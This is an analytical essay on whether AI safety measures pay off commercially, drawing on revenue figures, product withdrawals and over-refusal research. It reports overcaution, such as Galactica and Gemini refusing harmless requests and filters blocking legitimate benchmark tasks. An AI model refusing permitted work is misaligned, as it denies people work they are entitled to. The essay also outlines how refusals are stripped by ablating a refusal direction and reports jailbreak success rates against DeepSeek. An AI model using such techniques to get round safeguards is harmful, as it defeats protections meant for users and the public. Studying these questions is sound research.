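Anthropic is the obvious company for testing whether safety sells, because it promotes itself as careful and gets most of its revenue from businesses. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. *Meet the father of Claude*, an article by the investment firm InterCapital, says this structure and a steady flow of published safety research are part of why Anthropic appeals to regulated industries, but it lists coding first among Claude's selling points.

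Anthropic's revenue has certainly grown fast.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Most of this growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Sacra reports that its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. If both figures compare the same periods, existing customers provided about three quarters of the revenue. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, had estimated in June that retention was between 140 and 170 percent, badly underestimating how much customers were expanding their use.

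A safety reputation could plausibly help a company pass a bank's first review, but it is less obvious why it would lead the same bank to spend nine times as much a year later. Coding agents are a simpler explanation. An agent may call the model many times while it reads files, edits them and runs tests, so a customer that delegates longer tasks pays far more even with the same number of programmers. Training that makes agents dependable may also have contributed to the growth, because businesses might delegate less to a model that ignored instructions or broke things. Such training would be closer to the helpfulness side of RLHF than to refusals or filters.

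The slowdown between the second and third quarters is more informative than the overall growth, because Anthropic's growth fell by two thirds while its reputation for safety stayed much the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, since customers disliked several Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip and problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. The weeks when export controls took Fable 5 off the market can't explain the slowdown, because nearly all of them fell in the second quarter.

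The problem with Fable's data shows that safeguards can harm one kind of trust while helping another. A company that monitors conversations for misuse may need to store them for a while, which a hospital or law firm may refuse to allow.

Price seems to have mattered less to Anthropic's total revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the same amount of use would have produced third-quarter growth of about 52 percent instead of 47. Rivals' prices may have mattered more. OpenAI had been cutting prices for developers, and in mid-August its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than a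 bank with a signed contract.

Coding performance fits the evidence better, though not perfectly. PitchBook reports that in June, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 percent. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Mowshowitz says people disliked, so a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that customers will like a model. Sacra says companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a particular task. A company that chose its supplier mainly for its safety culture would have little reason to switch in this way.

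Surveys of model choice support the same conclusion but are less independent than they look. InterCapital cites "independent" survey data that puts Claude's share of businesses' coding work at 42 to 54 percent, against about 21 percent for OpenAI. The 42 and 21 percent figures match those that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published in July 2025 from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers. Even a random sample of that size would give the 42 percent figure a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Menlo also found that only 11 percent of respondents had switched suppliers in the previous year, and that buyers who changed models did so mainly for better performance. An investor in a company known for safety had no special reason to exaggerate the role of performance.

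Customers also switch AI providers for reasons unrelated to performance or safety. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Other customers buy AI through a cloud provider or consulting firm they already use. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

Safety may therefore have won Anthropic some customers, but other things explain most of its growth. A generous assumption is that its reputation for safety raised its revenue by 20 percent. At the third quarter's growth rate of about 3 percent a week, Anthropic would then have reached any given level of sales about six weeks sooner. The industry as a whole would have gained less, because many of those customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google.

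Enforcing safeguards also costs Anthropic sales. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Some of these customers probably did nothing dangerous, since the commercial terms cover much besides safety. But the estimate is one of the few published figures for the revenue a company risks by enforcing its rules.

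The risk section of Anthropic's filing gives some support to the claim that safety helps sales, or at least that accidents hurt them. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage its business. Anthropic also warned that the regulation it supports could slow its growth relative to its competitors'. Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning shows how large the effect would be.

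### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

In 2026 the US defence department punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to how its AI could be used. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

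Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

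The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, and the results conflict. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

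On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

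The dispute began over contract wording, which sets limits differently from refusal training and filters, but the judges who sided with the government also considered training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). A buyer can't easily check what the next version of a model will refuse to do, even if it has read the contract before signing. For a military customer, a supplier's ability to train in new refusals may itself be a reason not to buy.

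Losing the department doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic much. The whole $200 million contract was worth about 0.6 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its fastest quarterly growth of the year came immediately after the designation. Indirect losses could be larger. According to Nolan's article on the risk factors, Anthropic warned in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A defence contractor, for example, might find it simpler to drop Claude entirely than to keep it out of one set of projects.

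The same government took the opposite position in June, when it kept Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Officials wanted strict limits on public use of a powerful model but very few on military use. Buyers usually want protection from other people's misuse and control over their own use, and a single set of refusals built into a model can't always provide both.

### Which safety research pays for itself?

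Buyers' demands also affect a technique's replacement time, because companies have a reason to develop whatever sells.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined which safety research companies have commercial reasons to do. It covered 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, grouped by approach. Thirty-one (39 percent) were about improving the use of human feedback, the category that includes RLHF. Ten were about robustness, which means making models behave well on unusual inputs, and none were about controlling models that might be working against their developers.

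Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. RLHF helps with both reputation and usefulness, so companies would probably have kept improving it after 2022 even if nobody had cared about catastrophic risk. Counting papers may understate the incentive, because a company has a reason to keep research secret if it also improves its products.

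*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found little company research on the problems that banks and hospitals complain of. Companies would presumably publish a lot about these problems if buyers were driving the research. The study covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, invented facts, persuasion or copyright, compared with 6 percent of the universities'.

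Companies may study these problems without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues point out that research teams have moved closer to product teams and that companies keep more findings to themselves, partly because evidence of faults could hurt sales or help people who sue them. Strauss and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed papers that mention these subjects only in the main text.

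Both counts begin too late to show how soon companies would have developed RLHF on their own. Christiano and others were working on it at OpenAI in 2017, when no company was selling a chatbot built on a large language model and no bank was asking for one. The commercial incentive that Delaney and colleagues describe was far weaker then. It can explain why companies spent so much on RLHF after InstructGPT, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have invented it just as early on their own.

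## What happened to products released with weak safeguards?

If refusal training and content filters were essential to deployment, products with weak ones should have never been released, been withdrawn or sold badly. Companies have released enough such products to allow a comparison, including Meta's Galactica, xAI's Grok and the models of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because these products differ from their rivals in much more than their safeguards.

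We can also learn little about RLHF from these releases, because only Galactica was trained without human feedback. xAI and DeepSeek both used human preferences to train their chatbots, so a model can have weak safeguards even after plenty of feedback training.

### Three well-known withdrawals

In mid-November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model that was trained on scientific papers and could summarise research and write articles. The team paused the demo on 17 November, within three days of announcing it, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Scientists had found that its text sounded scientific but was often wrong. One of them, Michael Black, warned that such text would slip into genuine scientific submissions, Silicon Republic reported.

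Galactica did have a content filter. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* describes it refusing requests about racism and about AIDS, which is over-refusal in a tool meant for scientists. Better filtering would not have saved Galactica, because its fault was making things up. RLHF might have helped, but ChatGPT was trained with RLHF and also made things up, and the public loved it when it came out 13 days after Meta pulled Galactica. Expectations probably explain much of the difference in reception. Meta had offered Galactica as a guide to scientific knowledge, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a preview that could be wrong.

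No regulator forced Meta to close the Galactica demo, and the model remained available afterward. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, note that anyone could still get the code.

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people because of problems caused by safety tuning. Gemini had started making pictures earlier that month, and users soon found that it drew people of many ethnicities even when they asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or America's founding fathers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

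Google expected to fix this within weeks, but it didn't announce the return of pictures of people until 28 August, 188 days after the pause, and at first only for paying users. The tuning was meant to prevent stereotyped and offensive pictures, so the longest worldwide suspension in this group came from a safety measure that Google had overdone.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 was mainly about privacy. The country's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI on 31 March, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until 28 April. The authority mainly objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and had not told them about it. A bug had also just exposed some users' payment details. Harmful output played a small part, since the authority complained that children could see unsuitable answers. OpenAI restored access with privacy notices, a form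 for objecting to the use of one's data, and age checks, so better refusals would hardly have shortened the suspension.

### Grok grew through its scandals

Grok is a better test, because xAI has deliberately given it looser limits than its rivals have. In March 2026, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said Grok's image generator would allow whatever an R-rated film may show, according to PC Gamer.

Grok's first big scandal followed an update on 7 July 2025, after which the chatbot praised Hitler in some answers, AFP (2025) reported. Two days later, a Turkish court acted against Grok for insulting the president, the founder of the republic and religious values. The court blocked only about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), though people often call this a ban on Grok.

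The second scandal, in late 2025 and early 2026, was worse. People used Grok to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into pictures of them nearly naked. One group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia that weekend, as Berry (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation of X, the social network where many of the pictures appeared.

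The blocks lasted about two weeks in Malaysia and three in Indonesia. In January, xAI added measures against requests for sexualised images of real people. These helped it regain access, although Reuters still got such images from Grok in February and NBC News found more in April. Regulators therefore settled for a partial safeguard. The blocks could have lasted much longer without any new measures, so this is one of the few cases where adding a safeguard probably brought a product back sooner.

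Grok gained users overall in the first quarter of 2026, when its image scandal peaked. SpaceX, which bought xAI that February, reported about 89 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of 2025 and 117 million on 31 March, a rise of 31 percent, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, an analysis of app data, found that daily use rose 56 percent in the same quarter, compared with 29 percent in the quarter before. The share of American users who stopped using the app also fell.

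The scandal may have slowed Grok's growth, or the looser limits may have attracted some of the new users. Apptopia's figures can't show whether either happened. They show that 82 percent of Grok's weekly American users in February were male, compared with about half of ChatGPT's, so Grok's appeal was narrower than its total number of users suggests.

Few of those users pay. Fortune (2026) puts the share at 1.6 percent, or 1.9 million people, compared with roughly 5 percent for ChatGPT in 2025. The comparison somewhat understates Grok's share, because its total includes people who only use its features inside X, and the 1.9 million excludes subscribers to X's own paid plans, which also include Grok.

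The scandals have also brought legal costs. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an automatically generated summary, reports that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. If that figure is right and all of it concerns Grok, it equals about 8 percent of the $6.4 billion operating loss that SpaceX reported for its AI business in 2025. That is a large sum, but too small to make a company with this much money withdraw a product.

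### Grok's customers in government and business

The US defence department didn't cancel its contract with xAI after the first scandal, though it had presumably chosen the company beforehand. xAI announced the contract, worth up to $200 million, on 14 July 2025, a week after the update, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. The department also chose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for the same programme.

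The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, was slower to make a deal with xAI. In early August it announced cheap government-wide deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not with xAI. Two people told Wired they believed Grok's antisemitic posts were the reason, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now, but GSA says current AI*. xAI got its deal on 25 September, at 42 cents per agency for 18 months (GSA, 2025).

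xAI reached civilian agencies about seven weeks after its main rivals. Some of that delay may have had other causes. The GSA told FedScoop that it had made no final decision and was still evaluating models, and one official said that staff planned to test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together before taking them to a safety board. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump in June. On the other hand, an employee quoted by The Independent recalled that managers asked about progress on Grok the week after the scandal, and that staff asked whether the managers read the newspapers. Weak safeguards therefore probably delayed xAI by seven weeks at most in this case, and the delay they caused could be close to zero.

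The deal did not bring many users. Federal agencies' 2025 inventories list more than 400 AI uses that name a supplier, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026).

| Supplier of the model | Federal uses listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

The comparison exaggerates how badly Grok did. Grok became available through the GSA only in late September, so it had little time to appear in a list for 2025. Microsoft's office software, which is used almost everywhere in government, also raises OpenAI's total. The list leaves out the defence department as well. In May 2026, xAI was one of seven companies that put models on that department's classified networks. Around 1 September, the department deployed Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for less sensitive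 work, at the same time as a version of ChatGPT.

Private businesses have been just as reluctant. Reuters reports that only 2 in every 1,000 users in Netskope's data were using Grok, down from a peak of 5. Netskope is a security company that monitors which AI services its corporate customers' employees connect to. Fortune, citing figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, puts xAI's share of business adoption at 3 percent.

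These figures are consistent with the idea that weak safeguards drive away business customers, but they don't prove it. Netskope had already found in 2025 that Grok was failing to gain wide use at work, so the image scandal can't be the whole explanation. A source at the defence department told Reuters that engineers there preferred Claude and Gemini partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok product in April 2026 because it had not met the department's requirements, but Reuters's source did not specify which ones.

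A shortage of chips was not what limited Grok's sales by May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from capacity it wasn't using.

Most agencies and businesses that avoided Grok, for whatever reason, could buy from a rival instead, so xAI's lost sales overstate the sales lost by the industry as a whole. No published figures show how many of these customers went without AI altogether.

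### DeepSeek's tests and its bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then tried 50 harmful requests on R1, using an automated method for getting past refusals, and all 50 succeeded. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a newer version of R1 with a common jailbreak. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test.

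These results did not stop adoption. The center also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown nearly tenfold since January. The center had a national interest in making DeepSeek look unsafe, but no obvious reason to exaggerate its popularity.

Governments restricted DeepSeek mostly because of where its data goes. Fortune (2025) reported that Italy ordered a nationwide block in late January 2025 over user data, and that Taiwan, Australia and South Korea kept the app off government systems in early February. The Czech government banned it from public administration in July, and Germany asked Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. Insurance Journal (2026), which lists these measures, notes that DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. R1 would have faced nearly the same bans even if it had refused every malicious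 request.

Italy's competition authority came closest to objecting to what DeepSeek's model wrote. It opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that answers could be false, according to Malay Mail (2025). Malay Mail also lists India's finance ministry, which told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work, so weak safeguards can't have been its reason.

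Fortune (2025) reported that South Korea removed the app from local app stores on 15 February 2025, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

Businesses could avoid these data worries because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a company can run R1 on its own servers and send nothing to China. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 through their cloud platforms within about ten days of its release. Customers there could add the platform's content filters, which is one way a model with weak safeguards can reach cautious buyers.

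DeepSeek's chatbot firmly refuses some requests, such as questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who expect them to avoid banned political content, so refusals and filters were a condition of launching a chatbot in China. The government's main concern was political control, but the techniques are much the same as those used for safety, and any estimate of how much they sped up deployment worldwide should include Chinese chatbots.

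### Models with their refusals removed

Once a company releases a model for download, users can remove its refusals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed a simple way to do this. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a chat model and recorded the numbers inside it at a chosen point. They then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result was a single direction, a pattern of numbers that marks a request as one to refuse. When they altered the model so that it could no longer represent that direction, it mostly stopped refusing, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

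Hobbyists now routinely modify AI models to weaken their safeguards. Bahrad Sokhansanj counted more than 8,000 such models on a model-sharing site in 2025. In a sample, unmodified models complied with about a fifth of unsafe requests, while modified ones complied with about four fifths. Models from a small group of uploaders accounted for most of the downloads.

The modified models make it unusually easy to distinguish the effects of instruction training from those of refusal training, because they keep the feedback training that taught the original model to follow instructions and lose only the refusals. They still work well as assistants, so refusal training evidently isn't what makes a chatbot usable. Weak safeguards also didn't delay these models, which often appear within days of the original.

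Models without refusals have had little commercial importance so far. Searches found no estimate of their share of all AI use. Download counts are a poor substitute because they can include repeated downloads by someone who never uses the model, and may count a company that serves a million people only once. Most businesses have no reason to prefer a model without refusals, and those that do, such as some makers of companion chatbots, can use one without saying so.

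### How much availability did these products lose?

A block in one country matters less to the industry than a worldwide suspension of the same length. One way to compare suspensions is to multiply the length of each by the share of the world's population it affected. Italy has about 0.7 percent of the world's people, so its 28 days without ChatGPT equal about 5 hours of a worldwide outage. This calculation is illustrative and assumes that people everywhere are equally likely to use the product.

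| Suspension | Main reason | Length | Equivalent worldwide outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica demo | False information | Permanent | Permanent |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Badly judged safety tuning | 188 days | 188 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy | 28 days | 5 hours |
| DeepSeek in South Korean app stores | Privacy | 72 days | 11 hours at most |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexualised images | 2 to 3 weeks | About 20 hours |

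Once a company has decided to launch a product with weak safeguards, it has usually been able to keep it on the market. The blocks on Grok are the only interruption that weak safeguards clearly caused, and Grok lost the equivalent of less than a day of availability. Stable Diffusion stayed available with far fewer restrictions than DALL·E, and Microsoft kept Sydney open but shortened its conversations.

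Future losses could be larger. SpaceX warned in its share prospectus that investigations into Grok's images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". By the same method, losing access to the European Union for a year would equal losing about 20 days of access worldwide. The loss would be far larger if measured by revenue, since Europeans can pay more than most people.

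### The products nobody released

The comparison group leaves out products that companies never launched because the safeguards were too weak. Suppose 20 companies each build a chatbot with weak safeguards. Eight decide not to release theirs for that reason, and one of the other 12 has to withdraw its chatbot after a scandal. Weak safeguards stopped nine of the 20 products, or 45 percent, but an outsider who sees only the 12 released products would count one failure, or about 8 percent.

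Some products that companies held back or cancelled are partly known to the public. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot private for years, and OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. Most abandoned projects at banks, hospitals and small software companies never become public, and these organisations have the most to lose from an embarrassing chatbot.

The companies that did launch are also unusual. Musk owned the social network that distributed Grok and could pay for lawyers, and DeepSeek's parent was a hedge fund that didn't need the chatbot to make money. A start-up that depended on a few corporate customers might not have survived a scandal like either of Grok's. These cases therefore show that weak safeguards need not stop a launch by an owner who can withstand the consequences, but not how many other owners decided against launching because of them.

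Grok's history doesn't include a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market over one reported weakness but kept buying Grok after both scandals. Tolerance for weak safeguards seems to depend on what a model can do, so Grok's history is a poor guide to the most powerful models of 2026.

### Trust that other companies built

A product with weak safeguards may also benefit from its rivals' caution. By the time xAI released Grok to the public, hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, mostly without harm, and businesses had begun to treat chatbots as ordinary software. If early chatbots had all behaved as Grok did in July 2025, the public and regulators might have become hostile to the whole industry.

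Because of this kind of trust, comparisons between companies understate the effect of safeguards on sales. Suppose there are ten equal companies, a company's own safeguards raise its sales by 2 percentage points, and each company that has safeguards also raises everyone's sales by 1 point. With safeguards at all ten, each company gains 12 points. If one drops them, it still gains 9 points from the others' safeguards, while its nine rivals gain 11 each. An outsider comparing them would see a difference of 2 points and might conclude that safeguards hardly matter, even though each company would lose 12 points if all ten dropped them.

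SpaceX's *S-1/A* warns investors that controversial data practices by scientists, engineers and users could damage the acceptance of AI in general, including the company's own products. Such a warning is weak evidence that this happens, and Grok's rivals showed little sign of it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, just after Grok's image scandal. Customers seem to have blamed Grok rather than chatbots in general, which suggests that by 2026 a company's reputation depended mostly on its own products. This may have been different in early 2023, when most people had tried only one chatbot and a disaster with ChatGPT could have put them off chatbots altogether.

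## How much do refusals and filters hold back use?

Safeguards can also make a company lose customers. People get annoyed when a model refuses a harmless request, filters use computing power that could serve other customers, and monitoring for misuse may require storing conversations that a customer wants deleted. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever capability, speed, money or customers a developer gives up to make a model safer. An estimate of how much safety techniques sped up deployment should subtract this tax.

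### Small models paid, large ones didn't

The early worry was that training a model to be polite and careful might make it worse at everything else. OpenAI saw some decline with InstructGPT. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested for it in models of several sizes they were training to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", an aim from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

Bai and colleagues averaged each model's scores on seven standard tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. After RLHF, the small models did much worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the questions came without worked examples, and about as well with them. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already been fine-tuned on code. They called these gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that people who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about RLHF's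 effects.

The result is good evidence that RLHF as a whole need not make a large model less capable, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of refusals. The model was trained to be helpful as well as harmless, so a gain from following instructions better could hide a loss from refusing too much. Standard test questions also rarely give a model reason to refuse.

### What people do after a refusal

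Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how refusals fare in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the answers in nearly 50,000 comparisons. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems harmful, while in a technical refusal it declines because it lacks an ability or some information, such as today's share prices.

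| Type of answer | Wins against all answers | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win well under half the time because visitors can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did less badly when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and also when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the person had asked.

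These votes probably exaggerate the commercial cost of refusals. A visitor who votes against a refusal has often just seen another model answer the same request, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. Visitors also give up nothing by voting, so their votes don't show whether they would stop using the product. Requests that models refuse are also unusual, so the gap between 8 and 36 percent partly reflects differences between the requests.

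Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people sent another message after a model refused or answered their request. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev looked for this variation in public logs of conversations with 15 models and adjusted for the content and riskiness of each request.

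Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the estimates for some models a great deal. With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points. Most of the gap arose because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does.

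The loss also varied between versions and users. For GPT-4, it fell from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 in the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample with many more risky requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so another message doesn't always mean that the user is satisfied.

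Kireyev's users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research sites, and the study covers only English requests with some sign of risk. It also measures whether a conversation continued, not whether the person came back the next day. Its figures still give a rough idea of how lost use varies by product. If a refusal makes 10 in 100 people stop, an office assistant that refuses something in 1 percent of conversations would lose 1 conversation in 1,000, while a role-play app that refuses something in 20 percent would lose 20 in 1,000.

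Developers can make refusals less annoying by giving partial answers instead of flat refusals. In an experiment with about 480 people, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial answers the mildest. The way the model responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. OpenAI's switch to partial answers in GPT-5 therefore probably annoyed fewer customers, even if the model withheld the same dangerous details.

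### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers have built benchmarks for over-refusal, including XSTest in 2024 and OR-Bench in 2025. Kireyev points out that these tests measure how a model behaves but not how users respond.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports the company's own tests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages, with separate sets of harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with the written instructions it adds in its Claude.ai app.

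| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, in the app | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

For Fable 5.1, the app's instructions cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 5.3 to 0.5 percent, but also led the model to refuse about 1 in 300 harmless ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile, especially since most everyday requests don't involve sensitive subjects. Other companies' models may do worse, and a company that writes its own test may miss the requests its model handles badly.

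Anthropic ran these tests with its content filters off, but customers use the models with the filters on, so they will see more blocked requests than the table shows. If the table is roughly right, refusal training now causes few of the mistakes customers complain about, and the filters cause most of them.

### What a filter costs to run

Anthropic calls its main filters constitutional classifiers, after the written rules it uses to generate their training examples. The first paper about them, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also reports that they increased the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent, even though Anthropic had built them on a small model to save money. As a result, the same chips can serve about 19 percent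 fewer requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it runs. Only the exchanges that the probe flags go to larger classifiers. Of the four systems in the paper, this one was the hardest to get past and used the least computing power, with what the paper calls "acceptable refusal rates". Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters work in a similar way.

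The saving depends on how many requests the probe flags for a full check. If a full check adds 23.7 percent to the cost of a request and the probe flags 1 request in 20, the average extra cost is about 1.2 percent, plus a little for the probe. At that level, the filter would cost a company less than wrongly blocking even a few percent of its customers' work.

### The same model with two sets of safeguards

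On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. As with the previous pair, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Fable 5.1's filters pass risky requests to a weaker model. Because the underlying model is the same, any difference between the two in test scores should mostly reflect the filters.

The clearest difference is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. The gap of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In relative terms, the filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 8 percent.

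In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page that attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic made the filters more precise before the launch, so customers of Fable 5.1 may lose less than 5.1 points. Paddo thinks the tasks contain no cybersecurity work, which would mean the whole gap comes from false alarms. This is plausible, since the system card says the test emphasises subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. But that emphasis doesn't rule out a few tasks that resemble hacking.

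The loss seems smaller on office work. Toolathlon tests whether a model can complete tasks in business software, data analysis and web research. In 324 attempts by Fable 5.1, the filters sent 11 to a weaker model for some or all of the work and stopped 4 altogether. The stops lowered Fable 5.1's score by at most 1.2 points, which assumes it would otherwise have completed all 4.

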